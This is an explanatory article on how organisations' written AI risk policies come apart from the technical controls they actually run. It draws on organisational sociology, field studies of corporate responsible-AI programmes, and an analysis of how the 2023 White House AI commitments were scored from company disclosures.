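# Decoupling between written AI risk policies and implemented technical controls

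## What decoupling is, and how a control can exist only on paper

In the sociology of organisations, decoupling is a gap between the rules and structures an organisation formally adopts and the work its people do. For example, a company might announce a new pay plan but pay nobody under it, or a school district might adopt a teaching standard without any change to its lessons. Sociologists have written about decoupling since the 1970s, focusing first on schools and hospitals and later on large corporations.

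Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) produce many documents of the kind the theory covers, including risk policies, ethical principles, pledges to governments, compliance reports, and safety frameworks, in which a developer states which model abilities will trigger which safeguards. Most of these documents describe controls, which are specific technical or procedural measures meant to prevent, detect or limit a harm, such as a restriction on who can open a database or a monitor that flags suspicious use. Outsiders can read these descriptions but rarely see the controls themselves. Anyone judging such a promise has to ask what the organisation promised, what it built, who judged the promise kept, and on what evidence.

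### Why organisations adopt structures they do not use

The founding text on decoupling is *Institutionalized Organizations*, by the Stanford sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977). It tries to explain why organisations keep adding formal structure (organisation charts, job titles, written procedures) that seems to do little to coordinate work. Field researchers kept finding that people broke the rules, left decisions unimplemented and let inspections become vague. These findings were hard to reconcile with the usual explanation, that formal structure spreads because it coordinates complicated work efficiently.

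Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt certain structures to gain legitimacy. Laws, professions, public opinion and the courts' notions of negligence establish which structures count as proper. Meyer and Rowan called the beliefs behind these structures "myths" because people take them for granted regardless of the evidence that the structures work, though a myth in this sense may be true. A firm looks prudent if it has a safety department and negligent if it doesn't. "No Smoking" signs protect a building's owner from a charge of negligence whether or not anyone enforces them. Econometric forecasts reassure investors even if nobody reads them, and when a plan fails, managers can cite the forecasts to show that they followed sound procedure. Organisations that adopt the expected structures attract money and support, and they tend to survive.

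General rules fit particular work badly, and rules from different sources contradict each other. Meyer and Rowan considered four responses to these problems and found a drawback in each. An organisation can refuse the expected structures and lose support. It can cut itself off from outsiders, who soon grow disillusioned. Its leaders can admit that the structure does not fit the work, which destroys the legitimacy they wanted, or they can promise reform, which concedes that the present structure is inadequate. Decoupling is the more stable solution, in which the organisation keeps the structure, lets the work proceed independently of it, and avoids occasions on which anyone would compare the two.

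In a decoupled organization, managers delegate to professionals and stop checking their work. Goals become vague and performance data disappear. Hospitals, in Meyer and Rowan's phrase, "treat, not cure, patients". Inspection becomes ceremonial. The organization runs on a "logic of confidence and good faith", in which everyone assumes that everyone else is doing their job and tactfully overlooks signs to the contrary. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, trustees and government bodies also accept credentials at face value, because doing so keeps the relationship more stable than inspecting would.

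Meyer and Rowan thought organisations behave this way to different degrees, along a continuum. At one end are producers whose output customers can easily judge, and at the other are organisations that depend on confidence. Buyers and governments can inspect and discredit a car more easily than a high school graduate. Most AI controls are probably closer to the graduate, since a customer cannot tell whether a supplier's monitoring is switched on. But that can change, because a tester with access to the system could inspect the monitoring much as a mechanic inspects brakes.

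The 1977 article is an argument and contains no measurements. It also leaves open what to call a policy that people carry out faithfully but that has no effect, and this question matters a good deal for safety measures.

### Two kinds of gap

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, called that case means-ends decoupling. The organisation carries the policy out, but doing so does not achieve the policy's purpose. They called the gap Meyer and Rowan had described policy-practice decoupling, in which an organisation formally adopts a policy but does not carry it out in daily work. Suppose a bank requires every employee to take a yearly course on the responsible use of AI. This is policy-practice decoupling if nobody takes the course, and means-ends decoupling if everybody takes it but the bank's systems keep making the same errors.

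Bromley and Powell argued that the second kind has become both more common and more consequential. Pressure for accountability and transparency makes it harder to adopt a policy without implementing it, so organisations implement more of their policies, including many whose connection to results is unclear. Bromley and Powell named three consequences: internal structures grow more complex as staff try to monitor and evaluate activities whose effects they cannot trace, reform becomes perpetual, and resources are diverted from the organisation's core goals.

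The distinction changes what evidence one needs. Attendance records are enough to establish whether the bank ran its course, but someone has to look at the errors to find out whether the course did any good.

### How outsiders come to accept the structure

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, applied the argument to American civil rights legislation in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992). The statutes forbade discrimination at work without spelling out what an employer had to do to comply. Employers responded with visible measures such as equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Some of these changed how people were hired and some did not. Symbolic compliance means adopting structures or documents that signal obedience to a rule without changing the conduct the rule is about. The management scholars Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy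 from Practice*, cite a case that Edelman and her colleagues studied at a small liberal arts college. An affirmative action officer there issued policy statements that matched the legal requirements but kept discretion over actual hiring and promotion.

Edelman's later work examined how courts treat these structures. A judge hearing a discrimination claim can quite easily establish that a grievance procedure exists, but has difficulty establishing whether it works. Edelman argued that judges increasingly took the existence of the procedure as a sign of compliance, often without examining its effect. She called this process legal endogeneity, in which courts come to take their idea of compliance from the employers that the law regulates.

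Michael Power, a scholar of accounting, described a similar pattern in auditing in *The Audit Society* (1997). An auditor who cannot directly observe good teaching or good medical care can still check whether the organisation has a system for managing it and whether that system leaves records. Attention therefore shifts from the work to the records, and organisations learn to produce records that hold up well when checked.

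Edelman and Power develop a point that Meyer and Rowan only sketched. In the 1977 account, outsiders mostly avoid inspecting the organization, whereas Edelman and Power describe outsiders who conscientiously inspect the part they can see and find the organization compliant on the basis of a document.

### Counting unused pay plans

For two decades most evidence of decoupling came from case studies, since a researcher needs an independent record of practice to compare with the policy. Such a record exists for executive pay. American companies must tell shareholders about new pay plans in proxy statements, which they send out before annual meetings and which also disclose what executives receive.

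*The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998) studied long-term incentive plans at 408 large and medium-sized companies. These plans reward a chief executive only if the company meets performance goals over several years. Investors wanted them because they tie pay to results, which also gave chief executives reason to dislike them. The companies adopted 197 plans between 1985 and 1991 but announced no grants to executives under 102 of them.

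They then measured how each company's share price moved when it mailed its announcement, compared with the expected movement of shares with similar risk. Over the two days around the mailing, companies that made grants gained an extra 1.85% on average, and those that made none gained an extra 2.13%. The difference was not statistically significant, and the gains had not faded a year later. The wording of the announcement mattered more than the grants did. Companies that explained an unused plan as a way of aligning executives with shareholders gained 2.83% over the two days, compared with 1.37% for companies with unused plans that did not give that explanation.

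Adopting a plan also relieved companies of other demands. Investors at the time were pressing companies to stop letting the chief executive chair the board that supervises him. Based on the coefficients Westphal and Zajac report, the odds that a company with an unused plan would make that change in a given year were a little under half those of a company that had adopted no plan.

Westphal and Zajac checked for grants up to the end of their study period and found that every company that ever made grants had done so when it adopted its plan. For plans adopted in the mid-1980s, this is good evidence that the companies without grants were not simply slow to make them. The evidence is weaker for plans adopted in 1991, which Westphal and Zajac could follow for only about a year.

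Their 2001 study examined share buybacks, in which a company's board authorises it to buy its own stock. The 412 companies in the sample adopted 544 buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990, up from 148 in the previous five years. While a plan was open, companies bought on average about 9% of the available shares per year. They bought less when the chief executive was powerful relative to the board, but this effect, though consistent, was small: a typical increase in power was associated with a drop of roughly 0.4 percentage points in the shares bought per year. Companies also bought less when their directors sat on the boards of other companies that had left plans unused, which suggests that the practice spreads through shared directors. Buybacks are a less clear case than pay because the plans state how many shares the company may buy but set no deadline, so a company that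 buys few has not clearly broken its word.

### The chemical industry's promise

Pay plans show that a policy can exist without being practised. Responsible Care, a programme the American chemical industry began in October 1989, raises the harder question of results. Public opinion of the industry had collapsed in the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded with ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, and required its members to adopt them. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. No outsider had to verify it, and the association had expelled no member for falling short.

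King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, asked whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They had a source of data that the association did not control: since 1987 American plants above a certain size have had to report their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency. The study covers 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Raw tonnage would have misled, so King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its danger, using the amount that triggers an emergency report when spilled. For arsenic that is one pound and for isopropyl alcohol 5,000, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much. They then worked out how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored each plant by the difference:

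relative emissions = actual weighted emissions − emissions predicted from size and branch

The firms that joined were already dirtier than their peers. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members in the main analysis. The difference was no longer statistically significant in a stricter version that compares each firm only with itself over time, though that version relies only on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox therefore did not conclude that membership did harm, but they found no sign that it helped. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and non-members accounted for the faster decline after 1990.

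The codes covered more than toxic emissions, and members may have done better in other areas, such as emergency planning. King and Lenox also had no data on whether companies carried out the hundred-odd practices, so we can't tell from their study whether members signed the codes and ignored them, or followed them diligently without their emissions falling any faster. This distinction matters for the theory, and the two failures call for different remedies.

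### Five stages of a control

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) separates the objective a policy states, the technical control that serves it, and the evidence that the control ran. The paper applies this distinction to AI agents, which are systems that plan and use software tools with little supervision. In one example, an agent handles a company's purchasing under a rule that a human must approve any order above 5,000 euros. The control is a gate in the software that holds such an order until an authorised person releases it, and the evidence is a log of who approved what, and when. Koch points out that an organisation can satisfy a governance framework while its agent has no working control of this kind. The paper is a design proposal and does not measure how often that happens.

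The purchasing rule illustrates five stages, which are this reference's own and not an established scale. The control is *written* when the policy contains the rule. It is *assigned* when a named person, such as the head of purchasing, is responsible for it. It is *scaffolded* when the outer parts exist but the part that would stop or detect harm is missing or not running. For example, the company may have bought the approval software and designed the form, but the software only records large orders and lets them through. The control is *operating* when every order above the limit waits for a person to approve it. It is *shown to be effective* when somebody has tried to defeat it, perhaps by splitting a 9,000-euro purchase into two orders of 4,500, and has recorded that the attempt failed.

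If the approval rule is in force but the control is still only scaffolding, that is policy-practice decoupling. Means-ends decoupling can arise only once the control operates. For example, the gate may hold every large order while the approver signs off on 200 a day without reading them, so bad purchases still go through. Auditors use "operating effectiveness" to mean whether a control worked as described over a period, which is distinct from whether it was suitably designed. A finding of operating effectiveness is good evidence that a control operates, but whether the control also limits the harm depends on what the description covered.

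A hypothetical insurer uses AI to sort claims and has ten controls on its checklist, each with a written policy. One control, the deletion of old customer data, has only the policy. Three more have a named owner but no tools: bias testing, supplier review, and testing before each release. Two are scaffolded because the program that watches for falling accuracy has its alerts turned off, and the incident form goes to a mailbox nobody reads. The activity log and the human review of refused claims operate but have not been tested. The last two controls have passed a test. An outside tester with a stolen password failed to get past the access restrictions, and staff shut the system down within the target time in an unannounced drill.

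| Stage that counts as "met" | What an assessor has to see | Controls that qualify | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | The policy | 10 | 100% |
| Assigned | A named owner | 9 | 90% |
| Scaffolded | Tools or forms in place | 6 | 60% |
| Operating | Records of the control at work | 4 | 40% |
| Shown to be effective | Results of a test against the harm | 2 | 20% |

The insurer can truthfully report 100% or 20% on the same day, with the same systems. Partial credit does not help much. Awarding a fifth of a point for each stage a control has reached would give 62%, which describes none of the ten controls. Evidence also gets much harder to collect further down the table. An assessor can read ten policies at a desk in an afternoon, while the stolen-password trial needs the insurer's permission, a skilled tester and probably some weeks. Assessors short of time or access will tend to rely on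 the top row, which is a small example of Power's point. The table is also biased because it counts all ten controls equally, although a working shutdown procedure may matter more than the other nine together.

### Lying, delay and disagreement

A low score on the bottom row does not show that anyone lied, because a lie requires a statement that the speaker knows to be false. The insurer's head of compliance would be telling the truth if she wrote that the company has policies on all ten subjects, but lying if she wrote that ten controls are running while knowing that six are not. The theory of decoupling adds little to our understanding of such a lie. Many cases between these two involve no plan to deceive. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews and found that firms under identical pressure decoupled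 in different ways and for different reasons. Where responses arose locally, without coordination across the firm, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes unplanned. Meyer and Rowan went further and called the good faith that ceremony generates "in no way fraudulent", since it may be what gets people to do their best under rules that do not fit.

On any single day, delay looks the same as decoupling. A bias test that the insurer adopted in March and will begin in June is merely unfinished in April. A delayed control has a date, a budget and some movement from one stage to the next, and an assessor needs at least two observations to see that movement. Open-ended promises, such as the buyback plans, make delay and decoupling harder to tell apart. A delay that is repeatedly extended is hard to distinguish from the perpetual reform that Bromley and Powell describe.

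Honest disagreement over what a rule means is the hardest of the three to resolve, because more evidence about the control may not settle it. Responsible Care's pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify how much. As King and Lenox noted, a company could meet it by using less office paper or by redesigning its production process. A manager who cut paper use and reported success may have sincerely read the code that way. A reading that the organisation published in advance, and applied even when the result was inconvenient, deserves more credit than one that appeared after somebody complained.

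### Whether a ceremonial policy can become a real one

Some would object that this account undervalues written policies. People can hold an organisation to a policy it adopted for show, and customers and journalists can quote the text back at it. The employee hired to run an empty programme may come to believe in it. Meyer and Rowan partly anticipated this objection when they observed that people who keep up a ceremonial front also commit themselves to making things work backstage.

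Responsible Care is a fair example of recoupling, the bringing together of policy and practice. It took more than ten years, and it came from changing the practice rather than lowering the policy. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the programme's defenders answered Lenox's findings by saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new mandatory security programme came with third-party verification. King wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, after some initial resistance, the industry changed the programme's leadership, brought in outside verification and set up a system for disciplining companies that fell short. He and his colleagues later found members more likely to have management systems that reduced the generation of toxic chemicals. King is describing the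 influence of his own research, so his account calls for some caution, but the new rules themselves are not in doubt.

By contrast, none of the 102 unused pay plans was put into use during the study, and adopting them seems to have eased the pressure that might have led companies to use them. Companies also appear to have learned from the experience. In the buyback study, Westphal and Zajac found that companies that had left earlier pay plans unused later carried out less of their buybacks.

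So the objection describes something that can happen, and the two cases suggest when. The chemical companies faced a government-run emissions register and researchers willing to spend years on it. King and Lenox guessed that self-regulation needs sanctions from "informed outsiders", and pointed to the American nuclear power industry, where a government regulator backed the industry's own safety body and in one case ordered a shutdown. They added that in many industries a lack of data would make a study like theirs almost impossible. But data alone were not enough in the case of the pay plans, where share prices rose even though every shareholder could read the proxy statements.

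## Responsible-AI programmes inside companies

Around 2018, technology companies began publishing principles for the AI they build, usually promising that it would be fair, transparent and respectful of privacy. Many then set up a responsible-AI programme to apply them. These programmes typically have a written policy, a small team of specialists, some training, software for testing models, and forms for product teams to fill in. Researchers have interviewed people who work in or alongside these programmes and, less often, sat in on their meetings. The researchers often describe staff who accept the policy, or at least do not object to it, but carry on as before. They rarely describe a plan to deceive anyone.

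### Specialists who could advise but not decide

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics at technology companies. They also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars on the subject in 2022, so the study describes a fairly early period. Product teams usually welcomed the ethics workers, but the ethics workers could require very little of them. Senior managers had not given the ethics workers authority over launches or a budget for work such as relabelling a flawed dataset.

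Product managers controlled the schedule, and company leaders set launch dates to beat investors' expectations. Teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model, when a serious objection meant a delay or rushed work. One director at a large company, who had no ethics role, said he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that fairness problems "rarely surface". Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

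Numerical targets also caused trouble, because companies judged teams on metrics such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics has no agreed metric. When ethics staff offered engineers a toolkit for comparing a model's performance across demographic groups, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%, and often nobody could tell them. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that slowing activity on the platform would cost less than leaving it alone, but he never saw evidence that strong. His team also had three different bosses in three months, and reorganisations like these broke up the personal relationships that ethics staff relied on to get things done.

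Few companies had a formal process for raising concerns, so employees who raised them took a personal risk. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to be the person who found a problem just before a launch, with no protection if he reported it. Interviewees thought the pressure was worst for colleagues from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work.

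Ali and colleagues call AI ethics a prime candidate for means-ends decoupling, but much of what they found looks more like policy-practice decoupling, as when a team skips a fairness review to meet a launch date. The evidence comes mostly from the specialists' own accounts. The researchers contacted more than 150 people and many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements, so it is hard to tell how typical the 25 interviewees were. One small check is consistent with the interviews. Of six product managers at large technology firms who answered an inquiry, only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company.

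### A well-supported programme that staff ignored

In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied a technology organisation with an active, well-organised governance team. They focused on staff who are not "champions" of responsible AI (the RAI of the title), meaning those with no formal role in it and no prior enthusiasm for it. Between April and November 2023 they sat in on three governance meetings, eight project meetings and four sessions in which a governance specialist worked with a data scientist, about 22 hours in all. They also interviewed two governance staff and three data scientists, and talked informally with two developers.

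Responsible AI came up once, in passing, in the project meetings to which the governance team was invited. A data scientist filling in a system design template skipped the sections on fairness and validation and completed only the one on data sources, which she needed for her own task. One developer said she would use the assessment templates only if the organisation made her. Another team completed them afterwards, and only to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns with a project, the immediate answer was that there were none.

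The governance team had written step-by-step instructions, run training, coached staff and checked on their progress. Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage had led staff to think of AI harm as a matter of race and gender, so they saw nothing to discuss in projects involving neither. Client deadlines also came first. Making the templates compulsory would probably have increased the number completed, but perhaps not the thought put into them, since data scientists did the minimum even when their own managers asked. These findings come from one organisation. The researchers could not record, so they relied on handwritten or typed notes, and they may have missed informal conversations about AI harm.

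### One form, from policy to product

Microsoft publishes an impact assessment template for teams to complete before they deploy an AI system. Suppose a property company adopts it for software that decides which lifts to repair first. (The lifts come from a fictional story in Nahar and colleagues' paper, and the company's procedure here is hypothetical.)

The company's policy requires a fairness assessment of every AI system before release. The head of data science is responsible for the assessment and sends the template to the team that built the model. One of the template's fairness goals is quality of service, for which the team has to consider whether some demographic groups might get worse service that a different design could fix. If so, the team lists the people affected, chooses which groups to prioritise and explains how the system might affect each one. If the goal does not apply,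 the team enters "N/A".

The model uses records of lift trips and past faults and has no data on anyone's race or sex, so the data scientist enters "N/A". The head of data science sees that no box is empty and files the form. The model goes into use with its data and ranking rule unchanged. Few people use the building's one accessible lift, so the software keeps postponing its repairs until the lift breaks down and traps a disabled employee for hours.

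A more careful answer would have noted that disabled staff have no other lift. The team could then have ranked lifts with no substitute higher. That would have required new data and perhaps a later release, whereas writing "N/A" took a few seconds. Because "N/A" is often correct, careless uses of it are hard to spot. If the team fills in the form after the system is finished, even a thoughtful answer comes too late to shape the first version.

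This control is scaffolded, meaning it has a policy, an owner and a form, but nobody with the power to hold back a release reads the answers. A small minority of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked at companies that had added such a reviewer. Product teams there had to complete an impact assessment at the start of development, and a committee had to approve the product if the assessment identified a "sensitive use". A client who receives only the finished form cannot tell whether the company has this kind of review.

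Nahar and colleagues tried to get better answers from the form by building a tool modelled on Microsoft's template. The tool uses a language model to write short, alarming stories about harm that the user's own system might cause. In a trial with 29 practitioners, those who saw these stories spent ten times as long identifying harms as those who saw plainer ones, and they thought of more kinds of harm. The trial measured only what participants did and said during a session, not what they later built.

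### An official platform and its substitutes

*Striving for Responsible AI* (Thuis and Levina, 2025) reports a three-year study of a European telecommunications company that had appointed a governance officer and set up an ethical council. A software platform for AI development was also a key part of the company's governance. Staff often did not use the platform as intended, and did governance work in simpler "shadow tools" instead. An auditor might therefore have wrongly concluded from the platform alone that little governance was happening, or from the policy alone that the platform was handling it.

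Frequent meetings to review models, community workshops and self-regulating standards helped narrow the gap between the telecommunications company's policy and its daily work. Thuis and Levina credit the discussion itself, through which staff came to share norms about AI. Discussion can't be the whole explanation, since the governance team in the non-champions study also talked to data scientists at length, one to one, with little effect. The telecommunications company's meetings were frequent and dealt with particular models, and the researchers followed it for three years, compared with eight months in the non-champions study. These factors may account for some of the difference in results.

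In a large group, head office may not know whether its policy has taken effect. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Stanford and the luxury group LVMH, describes a multinational with more than 50 business units. In 2024 its responsible-AI charter applied to every unit and left each to build its own means of complying, while head office was still developing a way to check whether they had. An outsider could not have told at that point whether this was decoupling or delay. The multinational requested the assessment itself, which counts in its favour.

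### Causes that recur, and what has helped

Horneber's *Understanding the Implementation of Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Organizations* (2025) reviews earlier research and concludes that both kinds of decoupling explain why implementation is weak. According to the review, AI practitioners can advance implementation as "institutional entrepreneurs" or hold it back as "custodians".

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of industry practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025, and reports progress. In the earlier studies, many developers did not see fairness as relevant to their work, and those who tested for it mostly did so on their own initiative or after a public incident. Studies since 2023 describe specialist jobs, established fairness tests and compulsory checklists, and some employers now count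 good documentation towards employees' performance targets. Much of the fieldwork described above dates from 2022 and 2023, so conditions at large technology companies are probably somewhat better today than that fieldwork suggests.

The same complaints recur across the studies, however. More than 120 mention that companies give responsible AI less priority than other AI development, which leaves it short of people and time. More than 120 also find that practitioners lack the expertise or training they need, and more than 100 find that the guidance is too abstract to apply to a real system. These counts show how often researchers hear a complaint, not how many companies have the problem.

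The lack of training leads to some clear cases of means-ends decoupling. Some practitioners tried to remove bias by deleting the data on sex, although a model can often infer sex from other data. Others ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that the model was fair, and an auditor would find genuine records of these tests.

Legal risk was a powerful argument for money and attention, particularly at companies that already had a compliance department. Customer demand also helped. Work on explaining models' decisions, for example, gained support once customers asked for it. Practitioners got more use out of tools that researchers had designed with them. Appeals to long-term profit persuaded some managers, but many practitioners thought these appeals led to superficial compliance. Regulation also has limits. In finance, human resources and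 healthcare, some organisations formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it.

"Helped" mostly means that practitioners said it helped. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. Three of the review's nine authors worked on the non-champions study, and five work at Microsoft Research, so the review is not fully independent of the other evidence here.

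### Whether "gap" is the right word

Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, question the assumption in most of this research that a company's principles and practices are separate. They argue that the idea of bridging a gap also implies that work runs in a straight line from one to the other and that neither changes in the meantime. In fieldwork with three start-ups that were reworking their principles and practices, they found that the two were intertwined and kept changing. If they are right, more toolkits and checklists may not help much, because these are designed to bridge a gap that does not exist.

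The University of Helsinki's *The Narrowing of Values* follows an AI start-up that began with many principles, searched for ones it could act on, settled on transparency and then chose to put it into practice through a register. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems meant to combat human trafficking. Many were sincerely committed to ethical work, but their professions and institutions shaped which problems they recognised and could act on. Choosing data is an ethical decision in this field. Features of escort advertisements that developers treat as signs of trafficking also appear in advertisements for consensual sex work, so a system that relies on them may flag the wrong people.

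The critique explains part of the evidence well. Nobody had decided what the principle required of the engineers who asked for a pass mark, so they were not ignoring it. The data scientist who saw no concerns may have sincerely had a narrow idea of what counts as a concern. The telecommunications company made progress largely by discussing its rules.

Other parts do not fit the critique well. In a start-up, the people who write the principles often build the product too, but in the organisation that Nahar and colleagues studied, one team wrote the templates and other teams ignored them, so principles and practice were separate. *Navigating the responsible AI landscape* (Cools, 2025) also found a discernible gap in 22 interviews at the BBC, although it set out to look for one. A team that fills in an assessment afterwards to satisfy a client has not reached a new understanding of fairness.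 Ruster herself, in *Responsible AI Practices*, lists power to act and organisational culture among the common barriers, which are close to what the ethics workers described in 2023.

A company's promise is easier to check when it is specific. "We build fair AI" means little until people work out what it requires of a particular system, and their answer may reasonably change. Anyone who knows the dates of the assessment and the release can check "We complete an impact assessment before release". But if principles can change freely to match practice, a company could never break one. The start-up that went from a list of values to a register may have learned what it could usefully do, or it may have lowered its policy to what it could deliver.

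### What 3,000 companies disclose

Outsiders seldom attend project meetings and usually rely on what companies publish. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. It used a language model to fill in a questionnaire from each company's annual reports, policies and web pages, but only where the text gave an explicit answer. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their own entries.

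| What the company reports | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy | 43.7% |
| Board or committee oversight of AI | 40% |
| An AI training programme | 31% |
| At least one kind of impact assessment for AI | 28% |
| A strategy aligned with a formal governance framework | 13% |
| A policy ensuring that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |

These figures measure public disclosure, supplemented by what companies chose to add, rather than actual practice. Using them to judge whether companies keep their commitments would be disclosure-based scoring, which relies on what an organisation has published about itself. The 12.4% would include a company whose oversight policy nobody follows, but not one that has people check every AI decision and doesn't report it.

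The researchers coded unclear or incomplete disclosures as "insufficient information", partly to avoid assuming that a practice was absent. Even so, disclosures alone cannot establish the foreword's conclusion that AI adoption is "clearly outpacing governance". The disclosures do show that companies report strategies far more often than specific safeguards. Weak safeguards would explain this, but so would the fact that a strategy makes better publicity than an escalation procedure. Investors receive the data and can use them to compare companies, which gives companies a reason to disclose more whether or not their practices improve. The organisation in the non-champions study could truthfully have disclosed its governance team, training modules and assessment templates.

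## The 2023 White House pledges, scored from documents and tested on content labels

In 2023 the leading American AI developers made promises to the White House. Some researchers have since checked those promises by reading what the companies had published. Others generated images, and in some cases posted them online, to see whether the promised marks and labels were there.

### Eight promises and their small print

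The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight voluntary commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made in July 2023:

1. Test models for dangerous or harmful behaviour, using both staff and outside experts (a practice known as red-teaming).
2. Share information about risks with governments and other companies.
3. Protect the weights of unreleased models from hackers and insiders. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.
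4. Encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for example by paying rewards.
5. Enable users to tell when audio or images are AI-generated, through watermarks or records of origin.
6. Publish reports on what each model can do, where it fails and what it should not be used for.
7. Give priority to research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

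Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed the commitments in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. They carry no penalties, and no one was assigned to monitor them. They are meant to last until regulation covers the same issues. President Biden called them "real" and "concrete" in the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

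The pledges are less concrete in the details. Where the July text mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful overall than any model released at the time, including GPT-4. Several of the promises therefore did not yet apply to a company whose models stayed behind the leaders. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), replaced this limit with models more powerful than the signatory's own best, which probably includes each new flagship.

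The fifth commitment covers only systems that a company introduces after developing its watermark, and it sets no date for developing one. The mark should identify the service or model that made the content, and companies promised tools for checking whether an image or recording came from their systems. The text does not require social media platforms to show users a label.

### Thirty points per company

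Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. Their disclosure-based scoring counted only evidence that each company had deliberately published by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis.

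A company earned a point if its documents met the criterion for an indicator. It got a zero if its documents gave too little evidence or if the researchers found no documents. A zero therefore does not show that the company broke its promise.

Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the other 117. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, though chance alone would have produced agreement about half the time, since companies earned about half the available points. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording, which suggests that a different team could have produced noticeably different scores.

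### Scoring one promise

The third commitment includes a promise that only staff whose jobs require it will have access to model weights. To earn the point, a company must have published evidence that it restricts access to the weights in this way. Limits on who can see data or code do not count.

OpenAI earned the point for publishing a description of AccessManager, an internal service that controls who can reach sensitive resources, including model weights. Cohere had written that only authorised employees who need access for their role can reach its cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools, but it got a zero because access to infrastructure is not the same as access to weights. Google earned the point for a statement that only necessary personnel have access for business purposes. The reason given for Google's point does not mention weights either, so it is hard to see why it was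 scored differently from Cohere.

Suppose a company keeps its weights on machines with no internet connection, admits six engineers, logs every visit and hires a tester each year to try to break in. It publishes none of this because the details would help a thief. Its control has reached the last of the five stages set out earlier, shown to be effective, but it scores zero. The method can also score a company too high. OpenAI would have kept its point even if it had switched AccessManager off the day after describing it. There is no sign that it did so, but this method could not have detected it.

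Some of the actual zeros are probably errors of the first kind. Google scored zero on weight security because the researchers found no information about how it protects the weights of Gemini, its main model, from theft. It would be very surprising if Google left them unprotected. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may stay silent for security reasons, and that only the sixth commitment required them to publish anything. But they argue that some disclosure must be possible, because at least one company earned each of the three points for weight security. That is a good argument for publishing more, but it doesn't make silence evidence of weak security.

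### What the scores show

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only about five months before the cut-off. The average was 53%. (Different versions of the abstract give 52%, 53% and 54%, while the body of the paper gives 53.3%.)

The best-known result is the average of 17% for securing model weights, with 11 companies on zero. The body of the paper gives 22.9% for the same commitment, and the detailed scores show why. Three indicators for 16 companies make 48 possible points. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two each, and Google and Amazon one each, for a total of eight:

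8 ÷ 48 = 17%

The detailed scores also give Palantir all three points by default because, as far as the researchers know, it does not develop frontier models:

11 ÷ 48 = 23%

The promise barely applies to Palantir, yet the company is a complete failure in the headline figure and a complete success in the other. The average is low either way, but it mostly measures how little companies publish about their security.

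Default points matter even more for the fifth commitment, on marking AI-generated content, where companies averaged 92%. Eight of the 16 received full marks because their flagship models do not produce images or audio. The other eight averaged about 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. Membership alone earned two of the 30 points, which accounts for up to 7 of the 33 percentage points between the groups. The rest of the gap may reflect better safety work, or larger companies having more people to write about it.

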